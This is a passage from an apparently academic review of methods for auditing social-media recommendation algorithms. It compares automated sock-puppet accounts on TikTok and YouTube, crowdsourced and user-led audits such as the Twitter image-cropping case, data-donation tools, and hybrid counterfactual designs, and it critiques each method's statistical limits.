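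It gives each video two scores between 0 and 1, rounded to the nearest tenth, for how closely the video matches the topic and how negative it is. These two scores form the state, s. The auditor sets a goal, g, in the same terms. For videos that promote eating disorders, the goal might be (1, 1), fully on topic and fully negative. The possible actions are to skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost.

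After each action, the software scores the next video and calculates a reward from its distance to the goal:

R = 1 − distance(s_{t+1}, g) / √2

The longest possible distance is √2, so the reward runs from 0 to 1. The software also keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a on a video in state s. It updates one entry after every action:

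Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α · [R + γ · max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

Here α sets how far each new observation moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The term in brackets is the difference between the software's latest observation and its previous estimate.

Suppose the account likes a dieting video with scores of (0.6, 0.5), and the current estimate for liking such a video is 0.40. The next video scores (0.8, 0.7). Its distance from the goal is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so the reward is 1 − 0.36/1.41 ≈ 0.75. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9, and say the best action on the new video has an estimated value of 0.50. The new estimate is

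0.40 + 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.40) = 0.48.

Liking that kind of video now looks more worthwhile. If the app had instead followed the like with a cheerful cat video at (0, 0), the reward would have been 0 and, with a best next value of 0.20, the estimate would have dropped slightly, to 0.38.

AutoLike's agent chooses actions that bring it closer to the goal, and anything it learns about the platform is a by-product. In active query selection, by contrast, an algorithm chooses the query expected to reduce the auditor's uncertainty most. AutoLike is also limited because its state describes only the current video, while the platform responds to the account's whole history. Liking the same video may have little effect on a new account and a large effect on an account that has liked fifty similar videos, but the table combines both cases in one estimate.

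### What AutoLike ran on TikTok

The full version was too slow for a live platform. Its table has 605 entries, one for each combination of 121 possible states and five actions. At the paper's estimate of 30 seconds a video, trying each combination once would take about five hours, even if TikTok supplied every kind of video on demand. Learning takes thousands of videos for each topic, and thousands more for each variation in the software's settings. TikTok also interrupted long sessions, either because it detected automation or because the user seemed to have been watching for too long.

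The researchers therefore tested a much simpler version that doesn't learn. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) scored each video from its description and the words spoken in it. The account liked videos that scored above 0.5 and skipped the rest. It did this for at least 100 videos, until it had liked four of the last ten, and then scrolled through 50 more without liking any. The account's actions therefore depended on the videos it was shown, although the rule behind them stayed fixed.

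The study ran eight experiments of about 150 videos each, including a control account that skipped all 200 of its videos. By around the hundredth video, the account steering towards pets had received three times as much on-topic content as the control, and the one steering towards sports twice as much. Those rates held over the last 50 videos, after the accounts stopped liking videos. The last 50 videos give the better measurement, because the first phase ends just after the account has liked several videos, which could partly be luck.

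Steering towards sad videos made a discernible difference only when sadness was combined with a topic. For these combined runs the researchers raised the threshold to 0.6, and the accounts received 1.5 to 2 times as much matching content as the control. The account steering towards sad mental health videos met its target after 125 videos. By then it had received twice as much matching content as the control, and by the end three times as much. Some of those videos dealt with depression, body image and self-harm. The researchers suspect that TikTok's algorithm responds more to topics than to moods.

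Each experiment used one account, so there is no measure of random variation to compare with the 1.5-fold gap. The control also liked no videos, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of liking videos on a topic from the effect of liking videos in general. A second control that liked unrelated videos equally often would have separated the two.

### Drift on polarising topics

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to 68 accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* to find out whether TikTok gradually moves users towards a divisive topic, away from it, or towards one side of it. TikTok showed these accounts more than 80,000 different videos. The topics were flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. All the accounts appeared to be in the United States.

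In the main test, each of 32 accounts was assigned one topic and one side, such as opposition to vaccines. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos. After a day's pause, it used TikTok's main feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days in September 2025. A language model, GPT-4.1, identified each video's topic and side from its description, on-screen text and audio transcript. If a video matched the account's interest or was about cooking, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. It skipped all other videos after a second or two. GPT-4.1 only applied this rule, whereas the language models in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* act out personas with randomised attributes.

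The topics fared very differently. Each had eight accounts, which makes up to 120 hours of viewing per topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic | Per hour, at 120 hours | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 | Cooking took over towards the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 | Topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
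| US politics | 5,117 | 43 | Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout |

An appendix gives lower counts for each topic (3, 121, 472 and 3,010), but the order is the same.

Only a responsive design could have shown cooking videos crowding out vaccine videos. A script that played vaccine videos from a list would have kept signalling interest in vaccines no matter how few the feed supplied. But the rule for how accounts behaved also contributed to the result. By the researchers' count of hashtag use, cooking was about 8 times as popular on TikTok as vaccines and about 150 times as popular as climate change. An account that likes both cooking and vaccine videos will therefore tend to see several cooking videos before the next vaccine video, and each cooking video it likes brings more of them.

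Pecher and colleagues reply that popularity can't be the whole explanation, since vaccines and US politics had fairly similar hashtag counts but very different results. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much the cooking likes contributed. To find out, the researchers would have needed vaccine and climate accounts without cooking likes.

A second group of 32 accounts began with 25 cooking videos and 25 on an assigned divisive topic. Soon about 70% of the videos in their feeds were about cooking or the assigned topic, and nearly all of those were about cooking. After three days, the researchers tried to correct this by having the accounts search for and watch another 25 videos on the divisive topic, but it had minimal effect.

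Political accounts with one leaning mostly received videos that shared it, and Pecher and colleagues found no drift towards either side. Four more accounts, run in January 2026, liked both left-leaning and right-leaning videos. The political videos they received leaned heavily to the left, at around −0.7 on a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), and reached about −0.8 by the end. Earlier audits, from around the 2024 US election, had mostly reported a tilt to the right. Pecher and colleagues think news events may explain their result, which is plausible for a test of four accounts over nine days.

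### Classifier errors inside the loop

In both TikTok audits, the software that chose the likes also counted the results, which makes its errors harder to correct than they would be with a fixed list of inputs. When Pitenin found a fault in the software that matched restaurant names, correcting it and recalculating was enough, because the fault hadn't affected the queries the assistants received. An auditor who finds that a classifier has mislabelled videos can relabel the saved feed, but the account has already liked the wrong videos and the platform has already responded to those likes.

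AutoLike's classifier made many mistakes when the researchers checked it by hand on 126 videos, half of them about mental health. Using both the description and the sound, it identified the topic correctly 81% of the time and the mood 78% of the time. It found 87% of the mental health videos but also accepted 26% of the others. In a feed where only 10 of every 100 videos were about mental health, the account would correctly like about 9 videos and wrongly like about 23, so nearly three quarters of its likes would be errors. The real figure was probably lower, because the test included many videos on related, easily confused subjects, and the mental health run required a high score for both topic and mood. The classifier also did poorly on some videos about eating disorders and self-harm, which are among the subjects an auditor would most want it to recognise.

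Such errors can reinforce themselves. The AutoLike paper reports that song lyrics in the transcripts confused the classifier. If the classifier mistook songs about heartbreak for mental health content, the account would like a few, TikTok would send more, and the classifier would count those as mental health videos too. The audit would then report an increase in mental health content when the feed was filling up with sad songs.

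GPT-4.1 did much better in Pecher and colleagues' test, with 95% to 98% accuracy on topics and 90% to 100% on which side a video took. But the researchers had found the test videos by searching for phrases like "debunking flat earth theory", and videos in a feed are often less explicit. All of GPT-4.1's topic errors in the test were false alarms. If it had wrongly labelled 2% of an ordinary feed as climate content, there would have been 100 false alarms in about 5,000 videos. The audit counted fewer than ten climate videos, so false alarms must have been rarer in practice.

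Missed videos are the greater worry for that result. When the model fails to recognise a climate video, the account skips it, which suggests to TikTok that the user isn't interested. Because the feed contained so few climate videos, a handful of wrong skips early on could have helped make the topic disappear.

Reusing a classifier also carries its faults from one audit to the next. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, for example, took its GPT-4.1 classifier from the research group's earlier work. Agreement between audits that share a classifier is weaker evidence than agreement between independent audits. An auditor can reduce the problem by measuring results with a different classifier from the one that steers the account, and by having people check a sample of the likes and skips while the audit is running.

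### What can be reached and what users get

Even with a perfect classifier, a critic can object that steering shows what an account can reach, not what people typically see. An auditor who rewards software for finding self-harm videos shouldn't be surprised when it finds some. Leaving aside whether it is ethical to steer towards such content at all, the objection is correct about frequency. The share of users who encounter a harm is

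P(harm) = Σ_h P(h) · P(harm | h),

where h is a history of videos and reactions. A steering audit picks certain histories and estimates the second factor, the chance of harm for an account with that history. It provides no information about P(h), the share of users who have it. Suppose half of all accounts that like every dieting video end up with videos promoting starvation. If one user in ten behaves that way, 5% of users are affected by this route alone. If one in 10,000 does, it is one in 20,000.

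Suggestion trees have the same gap. Haak and Schaer gave a suggestion deep in the tree the same weight as one directly under the politician's name, because they had no evidence of how often people get that far. They describe the result as the complete picture of the bias users can be exposed to, but it doesn't measure how much of that bias users actually see.

Steering is still informative despite this objection, because the effort needed to reach harmful content is a fact about the platform and affects how worried anyone should be. At 30 seconds a video, AutoLike's mental health account needed about an hour to reach its target, starting from a fresh feed and using only likes and skips. A result that took a month of careful searching would be much less alarming. *AutoLike* also suggests testing how easily a user can get away from such content, for instance whether skipping is enough. Its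 own accounts kept receiving on-topic videos while they skipped 50 in a row, though that is a short test.

Failed attempts to steer a feed are also informative. Pecher and colleagues' climate accounts liked every climate video that their classifier recognised, but still received almost none. A casual viewer who also likes cooking would probably receive few too, at least on a new account. But a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because it shows only that this behaviour rule didn't work at that time.

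The accounts also reacted far more consistently than people. Pecher and colleagues' accounts watched every matching video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it, and the researchers note that they tested only this combination of strong signals. Real users may watch without liking or bookmarking anything, lose interest in a topic for a week, or watch something because they are angry about it. An auditor needs evidence from real users to find out how many of them follow a path that leads to harm.

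## The case for inputs supplied by real users

Software that responds to a feed still follows a rule written by someone who has to know what to look for. Users often notice problems that no auditor thought to check for. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, then learned after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. An auditor who doesn't read Persian would be unlikely to test for that.

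Inventing more varied users helps only up to a point. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a researcher at a technology company recalls writing fictional personas to audit a recommendation system. The team's blind spots remained because the personas contained only what the team had imagined. Sock puppets with assigned personas have the same weakness, and they also lack a real account's years of searches, clicks and follows.

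There is also a historical argument. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) point out that social science audit studies often began as collaborations between researchers and communities, and that scholars think the field has since moved away from this.

### Three arrangements under one name

Researchers use "crowdsourced audit" for quite different things. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, the term means that people, instead of software, carry out simulated behaviour, while in *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) it means collecting data directly from users. It helps to separate three arrangements by who chooses the inputs.

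| Arrangement | Who chooses the inputs | Do the inputs respond to results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers follow instructions | The auditor | No, if the instructions are fixed | 200 Google users run the same 80 searches for Hannák and colleagues |
| Volunteers use the platform as usual | Each volunteer, for their own reasons | They respond to what the platform shows, but not to the audit's findings | An extension records people's Twitter timelines |
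| Users explore freely | The users | Yes, one result often suggests the next test | Twitter users test how the site crops photographs |

When participants follow instructions, the auditor has the most control but is least likely to find anything unexpected. The participants bring real accounts, but they look only where the auditor tells them to. Shen and colleagues add that such audits typically rely on paid online workers, who may not resemble the platform's users and are doing a set task outside their normal use of technology.

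### Users who start an audit themselves

Shen and colleagues call the free form "everyday algorithm auditing" and divide it into four stages: someone notices a problem, tells others, forms and tests explanations with them, and tries to get it fixed. An audit can skip stages, repeat them or stop early.

The best-known case began in September 2020, when PhD student Colin Madland posted a screenshot on Twitter to show that the video-call service Zoom had trouble recognising a Black colleague's face. Twitter used an algorithm to crop previews to the part of an image people were most likely to look at, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. Madland swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Other users saw the posts and began testing their own pictures.

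One user put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the algorithm might prefer red, because McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one. A new test swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

The first swap rules out a preference for one end of the image, and the second rules out a preference for the red tie, at least in these two photographs. Neither proves that skin colour was the cause, since the two men differ in many other ways. Users then suggested contrast, smiles and glasses as possible causes, and tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and even dogs. No auditor planned this sequence. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but users tried pictures that its testers had not anticipated. The company apologised, and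 it removed the algorithm in May 2021, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023).

How much users can find out about a system depends partly on whether they can run it at will. Guests noticed Booking.com's inflated scores when they gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and the result was 2.5 out of 10, instead of the 0 or 1 they expected. Anyone could check this by entering the same marks. A researcher who had also come across the problem confirmed it with a formal audit, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

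Yelp was harder to test. From about 2011, small business owners complained that the review site hid their positive reviews after they turned down offers to advertise. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums, where others suggested that the filter was catching reviews from users with few friends or no profile picture. The dispute led to nearly 700 lawsuits. None succeeded, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence. Only owners whose reviews vanished after a sales call had a reason to post about it. To test the claim, the owners would have needed to compare businesses that refused to advertise with similar ones that agreed or never got a call.

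A single example is enough to demonstrate some harms. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", nobody needed to show how often it happened or whether it happened less to white people. But the Yelp complaint was about a pattern, which a collection of examples can't establish.

Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by starting with famous ones and searching news and social media for more, so the list is weak evidence of how often everyday audits succeed. In one unsuccessful case, from January 2019, a user pointed out that the same Twitter algorithm had cropped the heads off two women in a picture, but not off the two men beside them. Few people joined in, and Twitter kept the algorithm. The users who started the two cropping audits had similarly large followings, and Shen and colleagues leave open why the responses differed.

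### Who does the work

An obvious objection to user-led audits is that most participants contribute very little. Li and colleagues examined 17,984 tweets from four of them. Besides Twitter's cropping, these concerned:

- ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the labels an image classifier gave to their photographs;
- Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old European paintings and made people of colour look white;
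- Apple Card, a credit card that appeared to give some men much higher limits than their wives.

The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to sort all of them by the role each one played.

| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Participants who posted more than once | 6% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
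| Proposing an explanation or test | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Offering evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| Spreading information | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69% | 13% | 8% | under 1% |

The classifier was right 88% of the time, so the shares under 1% are too small to trust. The evidence category also overstates deliberate auditing, because many people who posted their Portrait AI pictures weren't trying to audit anything. Even so, users did a lot of auditing work on cropping without anyone organising it. Roughly 640 of the cropping tweets (6%) suggested explanations or tests, and roughly 1,100 (10%) gave evidence.

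Li and colleagues argue that even short, angry or repetitive posts are useful, because together they attract journalists and put pressure on companies and regulators. Three of the four cases got a substantial response. Twitter dropped its algorithm, about 600,000 pictures were removed from ImageNet, and New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card. Portrait AI, which drew little press coverage, only added an apology to its app description.

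But the attention a claim gets doesn't depend on whether it is right. The regulator announced its Apple Card investigation two days after the first complaint, and about a year and a half later reported finding no unlawful discrimination. At least one critic disputed the regulator's methods. Almost nine in ten tweets in that case spread information or offered evidence, but most of what they spread was news coverage, which added no new tests.

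### What companies do with the reports

Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had already involved users in auditing their products. All 12 had trouble recruiting the people they wanted, and six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing relationships with users. One US company with few Asian employees couldn't easily find Japanese and Korean users to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries. Another team tried to list every relevant combination of identities and was soon overwhelmed by the number.

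Free exploration also makes it harder to set pay. A company can pay for a completed task, but it is less obvious what to pay someone for chatting, browsing or suggesting an explanation. Clear instructions would make the work easier to define and the reports easier to use. However, six practitioners worried that too much guidance would teach users to look for the same problems that the company's own staff look for.

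In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company discards the answers of a person who disagrees with everyone else, because that person is probably making mistakes. In an audit, that person may be the only one who recognises an insult, so some of the 12 company practitioners wanted to give weight to outliers. All 12 found it hard to combine and interpret users' reports, but all of them also said they needed clear numbers to show their managers and colleagues. When one of them presented users' experiences without a percentage, a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive".

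Eight of the 12 also said their companies would put certain groups' reports first. One expected the business team to choose a complaint from researchers at a major institution over the same complaint from a single user at a community college. Six feared bad publicity if users took their findings to the press. The 12 cared about fairness and had volunteered to talk about it, so companies in general may be less receptive.

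### Recording ordinary use

Many users who will never start an audit can still supply inputs through their normal activity. In data donation, people hand over records of what a platform showed them and what they did. They can request a copy of their data from the platform, which European privacy law has made easier, or install a browser extension that records pages as they appear. These records can help show how many people behave in the ways that steering audits simulate. But volunteers differ from other users, and their records can expose private information about them and others.

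Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran one of the largest projects of this kind. Its RegretsReporter extension let people report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, 37,380 volunteers installed the extension, and 3,362 videos were flagged in 91 countries between July 2020 and May 2021. Only 1,662 people sent those reports, according to The Daily Dot's *Most videos people regretted watching on YouTube came from its recommendation algorithm*. That is about 4% of the volunteers.

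YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers reported regretting, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate its own policies, study finds*. By itself, this figure doesn't show that recommended videos are more likely than others to cause regret, because recommendations might also account for 71% of everything the volunteers watched. The article also reports that the rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English isn't the primary language, which supports the argument for auditing in many languages.

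A stronger design records what the platform could have shown as well as what it did show. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi did this in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023), partly to answer the complaint that crowdsourced audits lack control. Their extension, Horus, recorded volunteers' Twitter timelines. The researchers then used Twitter's API to find out what the accounts each volunteer followed had published. For any group of tweets G, they calculated

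amplification = (shown_G / published_G) ÷ (shown_all / published_all) − 1.

Suppose the accounts a volunteer follows publish 10,000 tweets, of which 220 contain insults, threats or obscenities. Twitter shows the volunteer 1,000 of the 10,000. If it ignored tone, about 22 of those would be toxic. If it shows 33, the amplification is

(33 / 220) ÷ (1,000 / 10,000) − 1 = 50%.

The real result was close to this. Toxic tweets made up about 2.2% of what those accounts published in January and February 2023, and their share of the timelines was 48.7% higher (95% confidence interval: 37.6% to 60.8%). An earlier run with 101 volunteers had found a 32% increase.

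The main analysis of accounts covered 463 volunteers in March and April 2023. Tweets from the least-followed tenth of accounts took up about twice their expected share of the timelines. Twitter amplified accounts that shared left-wing volunteers' politics, but did the reverse for centre-right volunteers. There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse. The volunteers had joined after hearing about the project in the press, on the radio or through Twitter advertisements, and received a report on the political diversity of their feed in return. Bouchaud and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for all of Twitter, but they argue that a partial audit can still reveal a problem because a platform should work properly for every kind of user.

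The baseline accounts for whom the volunteers chose to follow, but it doesn't separate the algorithm's general preferences from its reaction to each volunteer's likes and replies. It also doesn't match the feed's timing. Three quarters of the tweets displayed were less than 12 hours old, while the baseline included everything published over the period, day and night. If people post more insults in the evening, when the volunteers are also online, even a feed that simply showed the newest tweets first would appear to amplify insults.

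*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Milli and colleagues, makes a closer comparison. The researchers collected the top tweets from each participant's personalised Twitter timeline and, at the same moment, from a timeline with the newest tweets first. Participants then answered questions about ten tweets from each timeline, in random order. Bouchaud and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report that users were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had chosen. Both timelines belonged to the same person at the same time, so neither whom the participant followed nor the time of day can explain the difference.

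### Changing what participants see

Even with a good baseline, recording how people use a system can't show how they would react to a different algorithm. Lam and colleagues propose a sociotechnical audit, which studies the system and its users together. In the algorithm part, the auditor examines how the system's outputs vary across users or behaviours. In the user part, the auditor changes what people see and measures how they respond. The auditor can't alter the platform, but can use a browser extension to change the page before the participant sees it.

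Lam and colleagues built a tool for this, Intervenr, and used it to test whether targeted advertising suits people better than advertising meant for someone else. In the first week, its browser extension recorded the advertisements participants received during their normal browsing. In the second, it paired participants at random and showed each person their partner's advertisements. Every advertisement was therefore one that a real person had received, and only the match between advertisement and person changed. Participants rated the advertisements after each week.

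Interest fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, and the feeling of being represented fell from 4.10 to 2.77. So the targeting made a difference, although people gave even their own advertisements only middling ratings.

Lam and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that people began to get used to their partner's advertisements. Interest in these rose by about 17% over the week of exposure, while interest in people's own advertisements fell by 1.6%. They suggest that some of the apparent success of targeting comes from repetition, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data.

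The evidence for this is weaker. In a statistical model that included both kinds of advertisement, only recognition changed significantly between the two weeks, not interest or representation. Every participant went through the swap, so there was no control group to show how ratings would have changed without it. The steady ratings for participants' own advertisements are somewhat reassuring, but two weeks is a short time. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants could still see their usual advertisements on their phones.

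### Cost, and tools for users working alone

Many participants drop out of such studies. Of the 600 people Lam and colleagues selected, 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished. Participants earned $10 for each of three steps, and 5,600 people had received 25 cents each for a screening questionnaire. At those rates, payments come to roughly $11,000, or $45 for each person who finished, not counting the time researchers spent building and running the system.

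Lam and colleagues answer that the software is reusable and ran largely by itself after setup. But they had to adapt it considerably for advertising, and they warn that Google's planned changes to browser extensions could limit it. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, all of whom were still paying users at the time. Some hope that users will organise audits voluntarily, much as people edit Wikipedia.

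Tools can also reduce the work for each user. Deng and colleagues describe Search Atlas, which shows how Google's results for a query might look from different countries, and IndieLabel, which helps people find possible bias and write a report about it. Users still decide what to investigate, but they don't have to build the test themselves.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, object that recruiting many real people takes too much time and money. They propose a "sandbox" in which one person can test a suspicion, for example that they see jewellery advertisements because they are a woman. A language model creates several personas that differ mainly in the attribute under test, each with its own schedule and browsing history. The software loads these into a browser, visits real websites and collects the advertisements. A language model then rates who each advertisement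 seems aimed at, and the user compares the results.

The software identified advertisements with 96.5% accuracy in a technical test. In a study with 15 people, participants found the sandbox useful and believed they had confirmed links between personal attributes and advertisements. This is good evidence that people can use the sandbox, but weaker evidence that their conclusions were right. For example, the model might assume that older people like cruises and give an older persona a history of visiting cruise sites. Advertisers would respond with cruise advertisements, which the model would rate as aimed at older people. The user would then conclude that age changed the advertisements, when the browsing history alone could have changed them. Experts who reviewed the personas noticed some stereotyping.

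A user could check this by giving two personas the same browsing history and changing only the stated age, but the history would still be invented. In the sandbox, real users choose the question but don't use their real accounts, which were one of the main reasons for involving them.

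## Designs that combine fixed and responsive inputs

An audit can combine fixed and responsive inputs. To compare two accounts, the auditor needs them to match in everything but one factor. Each account also needs a believable history and has to react to what it sees in order to pass for a user. These requirements mostly concern different parts of the input, so the auditor can fix the parts that the comparison depends on and generate the rest step by step.

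For the dieting accounts, the auditor could randomly assign stated ages to several new accounts and play each one the same 60 videos from a real teenager's donated records. All the accounts would then follow the same rule for reacting to whatever the app shows next, so any difference beyond noise would come from the stated age. A fixed script alone couldn't react to the feed, responsive software alone would start from invented tastes, and an audit with volunteers couldn't assign ages at random.

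Each part also brings its own assumptions, for instance that a history still means the same thing to the platform when a new account replays it in two days. Researchers have divided up the input in several ways:

| Design | Fixed in advance | Responds to the platform | Comes from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts copy a real viewer, then follow recommendations | The first 60 videos and the rules for the next 60 | Which videos the rule-following accounts watch | The viewing history |
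| Accounts copy a far-right viewer, then a centrist one | Every video | Nothing | Both viewing histories |
| Language models act out personas with randomised profiles | Personas, profiles and timetable | Likes, follows and replies read | Only the survey statistics behind the personas |
| Search queries based on a survey of voters | Queries, places and dates | Nothing | Some or all of the wording |
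| Accounts test families' worries about YouTube | Search terms and the first ten videos | Videos opened after the first ten | The research question |

### Copying a viewer, then following recommendations

YouTube's recommendations may lead someone to watch a lot of far-right videos, or the person may seek them out. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations by having automated accounts copy real people and then stop.

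They used desktop browsing records that the research company Nielsen had collected from 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From these they took histories of 120 consecutive YouTube videos and sorted each history by the politics of the news videos in its first half. They then chose 125 histories, of which 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 leaned far right to varying degrees. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. The paper calls the 125 histories users, but a few people must have supplied more than one, since the whole far-right group came from 90 people.

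For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four logged-in accounts watch the same first 60 videos, so YouTube has the same evidence about all four.
2. One account, the control, goes on to watch the user's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stop copying the user. One always plays the top video in the sidebar ("up next"), one picks at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
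4. The researchers score every video by the politics of its channel, with negative scores for the left and positive scores for the right, and compare the accounts over the last 60 videos.

YouTube gives somewhat different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories, so the researchers repeated the experiment 2.61 times per history on average. This produced 1,304 trajectories. For each rule, they calculated

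preference = y_control − y_rule,

where y is the political score of the videos that the account watched. Suppose the user's own next 60 videos average 0.15 and those of the up-next account average 0.09. The preference is 0.06, which means that the user's choices were further to the right than the videos they would have watched by following the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted the viewing histories using only the first half of each. If they had picked people who watched a lot of far-right content in the second half, that selection alone would have made the control accounts look more partisan.

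All four accounts ended up watching similar content when the history was centrist. With far-right histories, the videos watched by the three rule-following accounts were less partisan than the control's, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In the statistical model for the up-next rule, the gap is about 0.08 wider for a history with 20 far-right videos in place of 20 centrist ones. That is one standard deviation of the scores, or the distance from the neutral point to the edge of the centrist category.

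Homepage recommendations moderated viewing the most and random sidebar choices the least. The gap did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations become more extreme the longer someone follows them. Results were similar for far-left histories and for far-right accounts that also subscribed to their three most-watched channels.

The same design helped explain an earlier finding that people who watch two to four highly partisan videos in quick succession go on to watch more. If YouTube were overreacting to these bursts, accounts that copied a burst and then followed the recommendations should also have ended up with more partisan videos. But after a burst, the gap between what users watched and what the rule-following accounts watched grew, which suggests that the users' tastes had changed.

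### The dispute with audits that follow recommendations

Many YouTube audits train an account on partisan videos and then have it follow the recommendations, as Haroon and colleagues did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that such accounts receive politically biased videos. They object that this doesn't show how much of the bias YouTube caused, because the audit never measures what a similar user would have watched anyway.

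An auditor can't tell whether recommendations increased a person's exposure to far-right videos without knowing what that person would have chosen otherwise. Suppose an account copies someone's history, follows every recommendation, and ends up with a feed in which 20% of the videos are far right. Following the recommendations reduced exposure if the person would have chosen 35%, but increased it fourfold if they would have chosen 5%.

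They also object to the histories that some audits use. An account that has watched 100 partisan videos and nothing else may have a narrower history than any real viewer. Real histories also include music, sport and cooking, which affect what YouTube recommends. Copying real histories avoids guessing the mixture, and the Nielsen panel was large enough to include some of the few people who watch a lot of far-right content.

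The results of the two kinds of audit are more consistent than this dispute suggests. In a second experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, accounts that kept watching far-right videos kept getting partisan recommendations in the sidebar. This fits Haroon and colleagues' finding that YouTube recommends videos that match an account's politics. YouTube can recommend many more partisan videos to these viewers than to centrists, but still fewer than these viewers choose for themselves.

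The right comparison depends on the concern. A regulator who wants to know whether YouTube offers extremist videos to people already interested in them needs to examine which videos it recommends to them. The counterfactual comparison instead tests whether following the recommendations would make a person's viewing more partisan than it already is.

### How long a past interest lasts

The second experiment measured how quickly the recommendations change when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Accounts copied a far-right viewer for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to copying a centrist viewer. The researchers define the forgetting time as the number of videos it takes for the old interest to disappear from the recommendations.

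After roughly 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist viewer, whether the account had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly. Its average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and the change took longer for accounts with a longer far-right history.

Every account in this experiment watched videos from a fixed list, regardless of what was recommended to it. This suited the question, because an account that chose from its recommendations might have picked some of the lingering far-right videos and prolonged the effect. The forgetting time of 30 videos therefore applies to someone who stops watching far-right videos completely. A person trying to stop may still click on one occasionally, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would lengthen the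 forgetting time.

It also measures time in videos, not days. To make the experiments practical, the researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They halved the time spent on each video and the pauses between videos, with limits of 10 and 20 minutes. If YouTube gives less weight to older activity, a person who takes a month to watch 30 videos could see a different result.

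### What copied histories can't show

The biggest weakness is in the control account, because panel members chose their videos on YouTube itself, with recommendations next to every video. The formula's measure of preference may therefore include the effects of recommendations they had followed, either years before or during the same 60 videos. In their 2023 preprint, Hosseinmardi and colleagues labelled the control's score the user's "experience" on the platform, a more accurate name. To find out what people would watch without recommendations, an auditor would have to hide them from real people, perhaps with a browser extension like the one Lam and colleagues built to swap advertisements.

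The rule-following accounts also differ from people, who choose recommendations that match their interests. Suppose 2 of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far right. An account that picks at random opens one of them about 7% of the time, while a person looking for such videos might open one every time. The recommendations could help that person find more extreme channels even though the average recommendation is moderate. An auditor could test this by adding a fifth account that always picks the most partisan video recommended.

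The study also has more practical limits. Hosseinmardi and colleagues replayed the histories in early 2023, months after people had watched the videos, and the panel excluded phones. About 20% of the videos had no political score. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content, so they can't show that earlier reports of radicalisation were wrong.

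The researchers also reused about 150 Google accounts, clearing each one's watch history between experiments. They saw no trace of earlier topics in the first recommendations after clearing, but they couldn't check what data YouTube kept. The audit in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* also combined predefined sequences of videos with sequences chosen in real time, but it avoided this problem by opening a new account with its own phone number for each of its 360 bots.

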